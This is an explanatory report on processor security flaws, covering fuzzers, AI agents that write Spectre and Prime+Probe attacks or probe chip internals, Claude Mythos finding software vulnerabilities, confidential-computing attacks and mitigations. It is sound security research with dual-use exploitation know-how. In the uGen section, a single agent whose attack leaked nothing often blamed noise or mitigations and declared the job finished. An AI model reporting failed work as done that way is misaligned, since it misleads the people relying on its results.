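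The best test would be to watch systems where attackers are losing easier methods. These include cloud services that promise to protect customers' data even from their own administrators, and platforms that isolate scripts from one another and have few ordinary bugs left to exploit. If attackers start using side channels there, the availability of easier methods probably explains the earlier lack of known attacks. Years without attacks would suggest that the flaws are impractical to exploit, provided that such attacks could have been detected. Toolkits that are leaked or seized by police are also useful evidence, because they show what attackers thought worth building, even if nobody caught them using it.

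A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that attacks are rare when defenders detect a larger share of them. If defenders detect 5% of attacks, the chance that ten independent attacks all go undetected is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with about 0.1% if they detect half. Nobody has published a reliable detection rate for Spectre or Rowhammer across a large fleet of machines. Cloud companies could estimate one by running harmless attacks on their own machines, as Cloudflare did, and counting how many their monitoring catches. For Rowhammer, they could also search their ECC records for errors that cluster in neighbouring rows while one customer is using the machine.

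## How hardware flaws are found, and what AI changes

A small number of specialists found most known processor flaws by searching for them by hand. Attackers seldom use such flaws, partly because few people have this expertise. Automated testing has begun to replace some of this manual work, and AI agents can now do parts of it that used to need an expert.

### Finding flaws by hand

Researchers usually start with the maker's published material, such as manuals, patents and advice on writing fast programs. From these they guess how a hidden part of the chip works, then write small programs whose speed depends on whether the guess is right. Horn had to learn how Intel's Haswell chips store branch predictions before he could poison them. Domas picked an AMD family whose manuals documented the settings he needed.

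This method can miss a flaw for many years. Intel had sold processors that run instructions out of order since 1995, and researchers knew how to read secrets from a cache by 2006. Meltdown and Spectre combine the two, but more than a decade passed before several groups independently put them together, within months of each other.

That timing was probably not a coincidence. By 2017, several groups were studying how processors leak the kernel's location, the problem KAISER was designed for, and this brought them close to Meltdown. The flaw had gone unfound until then mostly because few people were looking. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) points out that we can't know whether designers would have caught these flaws if they had considered the security of running ahead when they first saw its speed. But the long absence of public reports before 2018 clearly wasn't evidence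 that the chips were sound. And if several groups can find a flaw at about the same time, one of them could be a group that doesn't publish.

Experts have also mistaken the cause of some flaws they found. Mosier, Nemati and colleagues (2025) showed in *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* that, on some Intel designs, many attacks previously classed as Spectre or Meltdown variants come from branch mispredictions in microcode. They call this class µSpectre. A fix aimed at the wrong cause may leave other routes of attack open.

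### Random tests on finished chips

Fuzzing means giving a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Researchers fuzz a processor by running short random programs on it. *Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts 19 earlier hardware fuzzers, only three of which tested finished chips. Nearly all the others work on design files before manufacture, mostly for RISC-V processors, whose files researchers can often get.

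The hard part of finding hardware flaws is recognising them. A crash in ordinary software is almost always a bug, but a processor that stops a program may be doing what its manual requires. A processor that leaks data through Spectre still produces correct results. Every processor fuzzer therefore needs a rule for recognising a flaw.

RISCover, which found GhostWrite, compares chips from different makers. Lenzen and colleagues note that this method gives false alarms where chips differ for legitimate reasons and misses any flaw that all the chips share.

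Revizor, a tool from 2022, checks a processor against a contract, a precise statement of what a program may reveal through the cache. A simple contract might allow a program to reveal which addresses it reads, but only on the path it is supposed to take. Revizor generates a random program and two inputs that should look identical under this contract. For instance, the inputs might differ only in a byte that the program never reads on that path. Revizor then runs the program with each input and records which parts of the cache the program touched. If the records differ, the processor must have used that byte while running ahead. Researchers can then loosen the contract to allow that leak and search for others.

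Revizor needs a contract that someone has to write and an emulator (a program that imitates the processor's instructions) to work out what the contract allows. *TREVEX* (2026), a paper from CISPA, describes a tool that needs neither a contract nor an emulator. It looks for data that passes transiently from one program or privilege level into another when it shouldn't. The researchers ran it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. According to *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), an outside analysis, the tool spent 25 hours on each chip, running 100 tests on each of about 14,000 instructions and repeating every test 100 times, for a total of about 140 million executions.

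TREVEX found a flaw in AMD's first two generations of Zen processors, called Floating Point Divider State Sampling. The researchers showed that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use it to read data belonging to others, including the operating system. AMD rates its severity at 2.0 out of 10 and says the operating system can mitigate it by changing a processor setting. The first of these chips went on sale in 2017, so the flaw went unnoticed for about nine years while researchers were searching intensively for similar leaks.

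The tool also found a new way to trigger an older flaw, in which a processor briefly passes on a wrong result from arithmetic with fractional numbers. The trigger that researchers described in 2021 needed inputs so tiny that the processor stores them in a special format. The new trigger works with very small inputs in the ordinary format whose product is too small for that format. AMD (2026) considers this part of the known flaw and says its earlier advice still applies. TREVEX showed that Zhaoxin's chips have the older flaw too.

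### Looking inside an Intel chip

A fuzzer works much better if it can measure which parts of the target each test reaches, because it can then build on the tests that reached something new. Outsiders normally can't measure this in a processor. Lenzen and colleagues did so on the Intel Celeron N3350, a cheap chip whose engineering mode other researchers had already learned to unlock. In that mode they could load their own microcode patches, and they used the patch mechanism to count how often each part of the microcode ran.

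The chip can redirect only 32 of its 31,744 microcode addresses at a time, so covering all of them for one test would take 992 runs. The researchers started with the addresses where instructions begin and then followed only the branches that the test had reached. In the best case, this took 32 runs.

Fuzzilicon detects flaws by running each random program in two versions, one of which has barriers between instructions to stop the processor from running ahead speculatively. Both versions should produce the same results, so a difference suggests that speculative execution changed something it should not have. A test can freeze the machine, so the researchers soldered wires to the motherboard that let a small second computer cut the power when necessary.

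The search produced five findings, but only two are new vulnerabilities. In both, the processor discarded work it had done on a wrong guess but left a write in place. One write could switch off every microcode patch, including the security fixes. The other could change where the processor looks for a table that helps control access to memory, which might give an attacker the kernel's privileges. The third finding was µSpectre, which Fuzzilicon rediscovered automatically. The remaining two were side effects that might reveal something about a running program, and one of them matches Intel's documentation.

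The two new vulnerabilities do not yet amount to an attack on an ordinary computer. The researchers put the dangerous writes into the microcode themselves, on an unlocked chip. A normal attacker would need Intel's own microcode to contain such a write at a point the processor might reach through a wrong prediction. Intel confirmed the scenarios but concluded that existing mitigations were sufficient.

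Fuzzilicon reached 2,867 microcode addresses, or 16.27% of the 17,624 that the patch mechanism can redirect. With feedback from the microcode, the fuzzer reached a given level of coverage about eight times as fast as without it. But the best of the four set-ups reached 2,528 addresses alone, and the other three together added only 339, which suggests that the fuzzer was running short of new addresses it could reach. Some of the remaining microcode may run only at startup or in special modes, so 100% coverage probably isn't achievable, and nobody knows the actual maximum.

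| Tool | Sign of a possible flaw | What the tester needs | What the tool can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISCover | One chip gives a different result from others | Several chips with the same instruction set | Flaws that all the chips share, and leaks that leave results correct |
| Revizor | The cache reveals more than the contract allows | A contract and an emulator | Leaks that the contract permits |
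| TREVEX | Data passes transiently between programs or privilege levels | The chip | Leaks that begin with a wrongly predicted branch |
| Fuzzilicon | A program's result changes when the processor can't run ahead | An unlocked chip | Leaks that leave results correct |

None of these tools uses a language model. TREVEX is perhaps the best evidence that many flaws remain to be found, because its mostly automated testing took about a day per chip and found a flaw that experts had missed for years.

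### Can AI agents write hardware attacks?

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write working code for two known attacks, Spectre variant 1 and Prime+Probe. In Prime+Probe, an attacker fills part of a cache with their own data and later checks which of it the victim has pushed out. The models were GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) and Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba, 2025).

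On their own, the models did badly. The best result was GPT-4o's 2 working Spectre attacks in 10 attempts. The models could often write most of the components but put some in the wrong place. In one example, GPT-4o ordered the steps so that the bounds check finished before the transient read could begin, and nothing leaked. Such a program compiles and runs normally, so the mistake isn't apparent from the code itself.

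The researchers then built a system in which one agent writes the code and another runs it and judges the result. The agents can look up short reference documents, each about one component of the attack, and use tools that measure the cache and count events inside the processor. To see which additions mattered, the researchers tested four combinations with Qwen3-Coder on an Arm server chip.

| Agents | Reference documents | Measuring tools | Working Spectre attacks |
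|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | No | 1 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 of 10 |

The measuring tools were no use without the documents. The agent in the first row had only the tools, and when its code leaked nothing, it often blamed noise or the chip's mitigations and declared the job finished. Adding the documents raised its success rate to half. Two agents with the documents but no tools succeeded only once, because the timings that separate a cached read from an uncached one differ greatly between chips and have to be measured. Adding a second agent to a system that already had both tools and documents made a smaller difference, raising successes from 5 in ten runs to 7 in ten, which could easily be luck.

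On an AMD desktop chip, the complete system succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model and the attack. A run cost between $1.15 and $3.01 on average and took about four to seven minutes. The paper's summary mentions a working attack for $1.25 in under four minutes, but the $1.25 runs took nearly six minutes, and the runs that averaged under four minutes cost $1.57. The researchers counted a Spectre attack as working if it recovered at least half of a secret's bytes, which shows that a machine is vulnerable but might not be enough to steal a key.

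These prices exclude the cost of writing the reference documents. Agents wrote those by comparing failed attempts with a working attack that the researchers supplied, and a human expert had to revise six of the documents for Spectre. The system could then adapt an attack to a different chip. It also handled five altered versions of the victim program, with success rates between 40% and 80%. This could help defenders test many kinds of machine. Dipta and colleagues argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, who would still need a lot of work to turn a demonstration into a real exploit. That seems right for now, though the researchers expect malware developers to use language models this way.

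### Can AI agents work out how a chip behaves?

Attackers have to learn how a hidden part of a processor works before they can attack it. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to AI agents, using 26 questions they wrote about features that matter for Spectre, such as how many return addresses a chip can store, or whether one program's branch history survives a switch to another program.

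Separate agents design the experiment, review the design, write the test program, diagnose failures and interpret the measurements. Before the experiment runs, the agents must record what each possible answer would predict. An ordinary program then checks the measurements against those predictions and sends the work back to the agents if a comparison is missing or the evidence fits more than one answer.

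Lyu and colleagues first tried the system on the XuanTie C910, the chip with the GhostWrite flaw. They could check answers to 16 of the 26 questions against independent sources. The agents attempted each of these 16 five times and were right in 65 of the 80 attempts (81.3%). They answered all but one of the questions correctly at least once, and always failed on how many instructions the chip can run before it corrects itself. A single agent with the same tools but no evidence check was right only 17.5% of the time, though it used about a quarter as much text.

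The C910's design is public, so the language model might have learned some answers during training. A second test reduces this concern. The researchers changed a simulated processor's settings and hid them from the agents, which were right in 83 of 100 attempts. When the researchers doubled the simulated chip's list of return addresses from 8 entries to 16, the agents measured 7.65 entries before the change and 15.75 after, numbers they could only have got from the experiment.

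The evidence check also prevented a mistake that a human might make. The agents were testing whether the simulated chip loads data before a program requests it. Reading memory in order was more than twice as fast as reading it in shuffled order, and without the check the agents took this as proof that the chip does. They had repeated the timing test three times but never ran the other measurement they had planned, of whether untouched data was already in the cache. With the check on, the system detected that this measurement was missing. The untouched data turned up in the cache only two or three times in 200 trials, and the agents correctly concluded that early loading was off.

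On a third target, the SiFive P550, the agents answered 23 questions and left three undetermined. This shows that they can adapt their experiments to another commercial chip, but the researchers had no reference answers to score the results against. The researchers haven't yet tried the system on the x86 and Arm processors in most PCs, servers and phones.

Neither study was designed to find a new class of flaw, and neither did. uGen rebuilt attacks that people already understood, and ProcReverser measured features that people already knew to investigate. Together they cover much of a specialist's routine work, but they leave out the step of suspecting that some harmless-looking behaviour can leak a secret.

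### What Claude Mythos found in software

AI has gone much further in software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They had identified thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them when the results came out. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

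The researchers gave the model a program and its source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and experiment. They ran many copies, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash the machine over the network.

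Mythos could also turn flaws into attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this and attributes the change to general improvements in coding and reasoning. uGen's success rates come from 2024 and 2025 models, and a jump this large is a good reason not to treat them as a guide to what current models can do.

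One of the software flaws, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, shows why these results may not carry over directly to chips. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame, but it also uses the number 65,535 to mean "no section here". If a frame has 65,536 sections, one of them gets that number, the two meanings clash, and the program writes outside its memory. Real videos use only a handful of sections, and random tests had missed the problem for 16 years. Mythos found it because it could read the code and work out which unusual input would trigger it. Most makers of commercial processors keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't read them, although the C910's design is public.

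The researchers also had an almost perfect way to confirm a memory bug, using a tool called AddressSanitizer that stops a running program at its first illegal memory access. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model reported with this tool's help were real. An agent with such a tool can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones without human help.

Mythos found one flaw close to the hardware, in the program that runs virtual machines on a host. The flaw would let a customer's virtual machine write into the host program's memory. But it was an ordinary software bug, which the supplier can fix with an update, and the model failed to turn it into a working exploit.

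### Which limits would greater intelligence remove?

Scarce expertise is the limit that AI seems most likely to remove. Phoenix tested only SK Hynix memory because working out each maker's defences takes so much effort. Adapting a Spectre attack to another chip is similar work, and uGen's agents have already done it for a few dollars. Published examples are also scarce, which Dipta and colleagues blame for the models' poor unaided results. But a dozen or so short documents made up for much of the shortage, and a system that designs its own experiments can collect the data it lacks.

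Better judgement would also help in choosing what to test. If TREVEX's pace of about 1,560 executions per second held for longer sequences, trying every pair of its 14,000 instructions 100 times each would take one machine about five months. Trying every sequence of three would take about 5,600 years. More machines would not help much, since each extra instruction multiplies the work by 14,000. Someone with a good theory of how a chip works can skip nearly all of these sequences. People found Spectre this way, without testing a large number of them.

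Recognising a flaw is harder to automate, but the final step of finding a leak can be checked as reliably as anything in software. A tester can hide a random 32-byte secret in one program and see whether an attack from another program recovers it. Nobody guesses 32 random bytes by luck, so recovering the secret shows that the leak is real. A failed attack reveals very little, because the idea may be wrong or the timing may be slightly off, and an agent can't tell which without understanding the chip. Experts face the same problem, and a more capable system should handle it better, particularly if it has to state its predictions in advance, as ProcReverser's agents do.

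Measurement is slow, and intelligence can only partly speed it up. If an effect changes the timing of an operation by δ and random noise has a typical size σ, averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise to σ/√*n*. Making the effect three times as large as the remaining noise therefore takes *n* = 9(σ/δ)² measurements, which is 900 if the noise is ten times the effect and 90,000 if it is 100 times the effect. A clever experimenter can often enlarge the effect instead, as in the second attack on Cloudflare Workers. But a test can't run faster than the chip, and some physical searches, such as GPUThor's search for usable bits, take days even when the researcher knows what to do.

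Tests also need the actual hardware. A thousand agents can each have an exact copy of FFmpeg at almost no cost, but the equivalent for a processor is a simulator. One that outsiders build from public documents contains only the behaviour they already know about, so it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has described. Outside agents therefore need real chips, and many different ones, because the same protection can work on one generation and fail on the next. Common server processors are easy to get because anyone can rent them by the hour. Testers have to buy phone chips, car modems and memory modules, and sometimes wire them to special equipment.

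Lack of access to a chip's interior is the limit that greater intelligence helps with least. Fuzzilicon worked because other people had found a way into the engineering mode of one Intel chip family. Lenzen and colleagues suggest that the flaw that lets AMD's Zen processors accept forged microcode could open those chips to the same kind of testing, although outsiders understand AMD's microcode much less well. A very capable system might find more such ways in, but until it did, it would have to test chips from the outside.

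Manufacturers don't have this problem because they have the design files, accurate simulators and unlocked chips. An AI system at Intel or AMD could read a processor's design much as Mythos read FFmpeg's code, before or after the chip goes on sale. This gives manufacturers an advantage over attackers, as long as they use it and nobody steals the files.

Outsiders can often copy firmware from a flash chip or an update file and examine it as software. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos can also analyse programs without their source code. Encryption protects some firmware, and copying a boot ROM may require exploiting another flaw first, but an AI system can search a copy without a laboratory. Flaws in BIOS code, server management controllers and modems will therefore probably be the first that AI makes easier to find. Spectre-type leaks in processors that anyone can rent seem likely to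 come next, since timing tests need no special access. Rowhammer and flaws deep inside closed chips should take longest, because even an attacker with excellent ideas has to obtain the parts and wait for the measurements.

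## Designing safer chips and containing flawed ones

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its design files before production can correct the design. After the chips go on sale, it has to rely on patches and workarounds. *Phantom Trails*, by de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, describes these as often incomplete or too slow to be practical. But to look for leaks in a design, designers need a definition of what counts as a leak. A processor's manual doesn't provide one, because it describes what each instruction computes but not how long it takes.

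### Leakage contracts

Revizor tests chips against leakage contracts, which list what each instruction may reveal through side effects such as timing. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to write these contracts for processors that execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Programmers keep secrets out of anything the contract allows to leak, and designers make sure that the chip leaks nothing else.

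*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a small processor whose divisions take one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. The timing depends on the divisor, not the number being divided, so the contract needs only one entry, which states that every division reveals its divisor. On this chip, a program can safely divide a secret by 7, but dividing 7 by a secret may leak information about the secret.

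To apply a contract, a tester works through a program one instruction at a time and writes down everything the contract allows to leak. The resulting list is the contract trace. Suppose two runs of the program differ only in their secrets, *s*₁ and *s*₂. Write *C* for the contract trace and *M* for everything an attacker can measure on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of secrets:

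*C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂) implies *M*(*s*₁) = *M*(*s*₂)

Spectre variant 1 breaks this rule if the contract covers only the path the program is supposed to take. A program that correctly rejects an out-of-range request has the same trace whatever the secret is, but the secret still changes what ends up in the cache.

Random tests such as Revizor's can miss a violation, while a proof based on the design files can cover every program. The contract also has to be useful, since one that allows everything to leak is true of any chip. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) reports that one earlier method of deriving contracts automatically could miss leaks, and another produced contracts that ruled out all branches and memory accesses. It proposes a method that avoids both problems.

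### What a proof guarantees

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved in *Granite* that a small processor with branch prediction meets a contract of this kind, meaning that its timing in every clock cycle depends only on what the contract allows. They checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies each step. They then combined it with a proof about an encryption program to show that the program doesn't reveal its secrets through cycle timing when it runs on that processor. Unlike testing, the combined proof rules out even timing attacks that nobody has thought of.

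The proof covers a processor that supports only some RISC-V instructions, runs one thread and can't change its program code while running, so it could not host the just-in-time compilers that Branch Target Reuse exploits. The researchers also excluded power consumption and physical attacks. The proof doesn't cover Rowhammer because Rowhammer happens in the memory chips.

The guarantee also applies only to programs that keep secrets out of memory addresses, branch decisions and instructions whose timing varies. Cryptographic libraries often do this, but most other software does not. A browser or kernel could therefore still leak secrets on a processor that satisfies its contract.

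Full-size commercial processors are much harder to verify. Each extra bit a processor stores doubles its number of possible states, and a large core stores a huge number of bits. Researchers can simplify the design first, but *DejaVuzz* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mistakes are often in the details left out. Lau and colleagues instead verify each component separately and combine the proofs, which should make larger designs more manageable.

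AI could help write these proofs. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. People would still have to check that the theorem and the contract describe what they care about. For large chips, this is still only a prospect. In October 2026, Reineke concluded that verification does not scale to complex commercial processors. Chip makers may have made more progress than they have published.

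### Phantom Trails and DejaVuzz

Fuzzing a design is easier than proving it secure. Earlier fuzzers for this purpose relied on templates taken from known attacks, which made them likely to find similar attacks. Phantom Trails needs no templates. For each random program, a simple simulator lists the memory locations that the program should read, and the tool marks everything else in memory as secret. A detailed simulation of the processor then runs the same program while the tool follows the marked data through the circuits. If any of it reaches the processor's registers during work that the processor later discards, the tool reports a leak.

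De Faveri Tron and colleagues tried this on BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core that runs instructions out of order. Within 24 hours, the tool found every Spectre and Meltdown variant known to affect the core. It also found a new one, Spectre-LoopPredictor, in which an attacker trains one instruction so that the processor guesses wrongly at a nearby branch the attacker doesn't control. BOOM's maintainers acknowledged the problem.

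Phantom Trails treats data as harmless if a program properly reads it, so it would probably miss a chip that leaks an encryption key while the encryption program is using it. Testing against a leakage contract could catch that leak. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies this approach to open-source designs.

DejaVuzz deals with two other difficulties. The code that trains a predictor and the code that exploits it often need to be at the same address, so DejaVuzz swaps one for the other during the test. Ordinary methods of tracking secret data also mark far too much. When BOOM discards a wrong guess, they mark all 736 fields in the queue of unfinished instructions. DejaVuzz compares runs with different secrets and marks a control signal only if the secret changes it.

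Xu and colleagues found five previously unknown flaws in two open-source RISC-V cores, BOOM and XiangShan. The flaws received six CVE numbers. Researchers had already tested BOOM with several fuzzing tools, so a design that passes a day of fuzzing may still have flaws.

These tools depend on access to the design. A designer can watch any signal inside the simulated chip and repeat a test exactly, whereas someone testing a finished chip has to look for a few known side channels. But a detailed simulation runs far slower than a real chip, and attackers can run the same tools on any design that is public or stolen. If a chip is already on sale, finding a flaw before attackers do only gives the maker more time to prepare a patch.

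### Memory tagging and CHERI

Hardware can also make it harder to exploit the software bugs that attackers often use to get onto a machine in the first place.

Memory tagging detects when a program uses memory that it shouldn't. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, and so does each pointer, which is a stored memory address. The processor compares the two tags when the program uses the pointer and blocks the access if they differ. If a program runs past the end of the memory it was given, or uses memory it has already freed, the tags usually don't match. With 16 possible tags, a random guess succeeds one time in 16, and a wrong guess typically crashes the program.

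Apple built a system called Memory Integrity Enforcement around this feature and introduced it with the M5 and A19 chips. Calif, a security firm, says Apple spent five years on it. Apple says the system disrupts every public attack sequence against modern iOS, including the Coruna kit.

In May 2026, Calif reported an attack that gave an ordinary user root access on an M5 Mac with this protection on. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Claude Mythos Preview helped throughout and found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types. But Calif says getting past Apple's protection also took human expertise.

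Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) explain in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that both bugs were in macOS software for connecting to file servers. Calif did not report a fault in the chip. One bug revealed leftover kernel memory, and the other caused the kernel to treat one kind of data as another. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6. The demonstration started from a local account on a Mac, so it doesn't show that someone could take over an iPhone remotely.

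The attack shows that tagging can't be relied on to make such bugs harmless, and the method might work again with a different pair of bugs. How much tagging slowed the team down is less clear, because nobody timed the same people on a Mac without it. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 that worked on the same two bugs for five days, apparently without gaining root access. This fits Calif's view that experts still made a difference, but it is one attempt with a different model.

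CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which contain an address, the limits of the memory they can reach and the permitted uses. The processor checks these limits on every access, and a hidden bit prevents programs from forging capabilities. An overflow beyond the limits therefore fails every time, whereas memory tagging catches it only if the tags differ. However, capabilities take up twice as much space as 64-bit pointers, and developers have to recompile their software and sometimes change it.

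Memory tagging and CHERI would both be useful in modems and management controllers, whose firmware has many memory errors, but neither can be added to a chip already in use. They also don't fix most hardware flaws. Rowhammer changes data without using a bad pointer, so stopping it takes separate hardware such as PRAC. Spectre can reveal tags to an attacker, and CHERI's checks help against Spectre only if they also hold during transient execution.

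### Separating programs and customers

Owners of flawed chips can limit the damage by controlling which workloads run together and what data they can reach. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), researchers used a bug in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 GB of memory on a DigitalOcean host from one rented virtual machine. This was a software flaw, but a hardware flaw that reached the host's memory could expose the same data.

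| Measure | Flaws it covers | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Spectre, VMScape and Rowhammer attacks by other customers | Paying for a whole server, including unused parts | Attacks from the customer's own programs, and malicious firmware left by an earlier customer |
| Core scheduling | Leaks between threads that share a core at the same moment, such as data sampling | Some threads stay idle | Attacks between programs that take turns on a core, and Rowhammer |
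| Site isolation | Spectre leaks within one browser process | More memory, because each site needs its own process | Leaks between processes, including Meltdown on an unpatched machine |
| Fewer secrets per machine | Any leak, by reducing what the attacker can read | Redesigning software, and delays while machines contact each other | Secrets that the machine is using |

A dedicated host runs only one customer's work, which gives the broadest protection against other customers but is poor value for small ones. Someone who needs 8 cores of a 64-core server pays for eight times what they use. A dedicated host also does not protect against untrusted code that the customer chooses to run. The Hacker News reports that the three flaws Google Cloud announced in November in AMD's latest server chips can leak data between processes inside a single virtual machine. Customers have to patch their operating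 system, then stop the virtual machine and start it again.

Core scheduling allows two threads to share a core only if neither needs protection from the other. If a customer has three busy threads, they occupy two cores and leave one of the four slots empty. Switching off Hyper-Threading would also prevent leaks between threads on the same core, but it would always leave half the slots unused. Neither measure clears the branch predictor when one program replaces another, so the operating system still needs its Spectre defences.

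Keeping fewer secrets on each machine limits what even undiscovered flaws can expose. For example, a web server can send signing requests to a separate machine that holds the private key, so a leak from the web server can't reveal the key. But an attacker who controls the web server might still be able to request signatures, and the separate machine becomes a more valuable target.

Secrets that expire quickly also help. The Branch Target Reuse attack took three to five minutes to recover a password hash, by which time a one-minute login token would have expired. Quick expiry helps less against an attacker who already knows where the token is.

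### Confidential computing

Unlike the measures above, confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the cloud company itself and from an intruder who has taken over its systems. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory and restricts what the hypervisor can do to it. The chip's security processor also signs an attestation report, which the customer can use to check what software the virtual machine started with.

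This is difficult because the potential attacker still runs the server. The hypervisor controls when the protected virtual machine runs, so an attacker can stop or restart it whenever that helps an attack. Three attacks on SEV-SNP published in 2026 exploit this control.

StackWarp, which CISPA announced in January, affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors when two threads share a core. Programs keep temporary data, including the addresses functions should return to, in an area of memory called the stack. A circuit called the stack engine tracks the top of the stack. In *StackWarp*, Theobald (2026) explains that rapidly switching this engine on and off makes the processor lose track of the top of the stack. A targeted virtual machine then uses the wrong data or returns to the wrong instruction, even though the attacker has not decrypted anything.

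The researchers reconstructed a private RSA key, bypassed password checks and ran their own code in a virtual machine's kernel. SecurityWeek considers real attacks unlikely because they would typically require privileged control of the host, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from attackers who have that control.

Mior, an attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with startup. The security processor normally fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team redirected these writes to a graphics card. The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. Startup finished normally, but part of the real table was never filled in, including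 the entry that protects the table itself.

The hypervisor could then change the table and turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine, which let it read and write the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also made a malicious virtual machine produce an attestation report that described a harmless one. They tested one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected. They had to modify the BIOS, but AMD's security model for SEV-SNP assumes that an attacker can do this.

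Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, only needs control of the hypervisor. AMD's processors predict where data is in the cache from a short hash of its address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose one that makes the processor briefly use someone else's data. AMD had issued fixes for leaks of this kind in 2025, but the team found a gap in them. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of its saved state stays in the cache without the usual cleanup.

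The researchers used this gap to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but they say a real attacker could reach the same point by running the machine one step at a time. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks of SMM memory and decrypted microcode patches. The patches could help other researchers study AMD's microcode.

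| Attack | What the attacker must control | What AMD could fix |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The host, with two threads sharing a core | Microcode that can be loaded without a restart |
| Mior | The hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Security processor firmware dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | The hypervisor | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

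As with other BIOS fixes, customers have to wait for the server maker to release the platform firmware. They can check for the other fixes themselves, because an attestation report also lists the versions of the microcode and the security processor's firmware, and they can refuse to run on a machine with old versions.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack that is much harder to fix. The researchers built a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and blocks selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The board costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, but the attacker must also control the server's software and have brief access to the hardware.

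DDRop works against both SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX, because neither checks that encrypted memory is up to date. Checking this would require tracking the latest version of every block, which adds a lot of overhead for the large memories in cloud servers. When other researchers attacked the memory connection in 2025, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were outside SEV-SNP's scope and that it planned no mitigation.

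TDX also has software flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical ones among more than 200 flaws that Intel and AMD disclosed in November. Confidential computing can still be worth using, because the operator of an ordinary virtual machine can read its memory without any attack, while a dishonest operator of a protected one must find an unpatched flaw or tamper with the server. Customers with data that the operator must never see would be safer keeping it on hardware they control.

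## How long vulnerable hardware stays in use and how much of it gets fixed

A hardware flaw remains a risk until the owner installs a working fix or stops using the machine. Large cloud companies plan to keep servers for five or six years, while cars and factory equipment often run for more than ten. Makers may stop issuing updates while the machines are still in use, and many owners never install the updates that are available.

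### Accounting life and actual use

The best public figures on how long servers stay in use come from company accounts. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight.

Most of the big operators have lengthened these periods since 2022. Amazon went from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In 2025 it went back to five for some of its servers and network equipment because technology was changing faster, especially in AI. Alphabet went from four years to six in 2023 (*The Useful Life Question*). Meta went from four years to five and then, in January 2025, to 5.5 for most of its servers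 (Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*). Microsoft uses a range of two to six years and disclosed no change in its 2025 or 2026 financial years, according to Hudson Labs. The increase from 15 years to 25 that it announced in July 2026 applies to data-centre buildings (Fortune, 2026).

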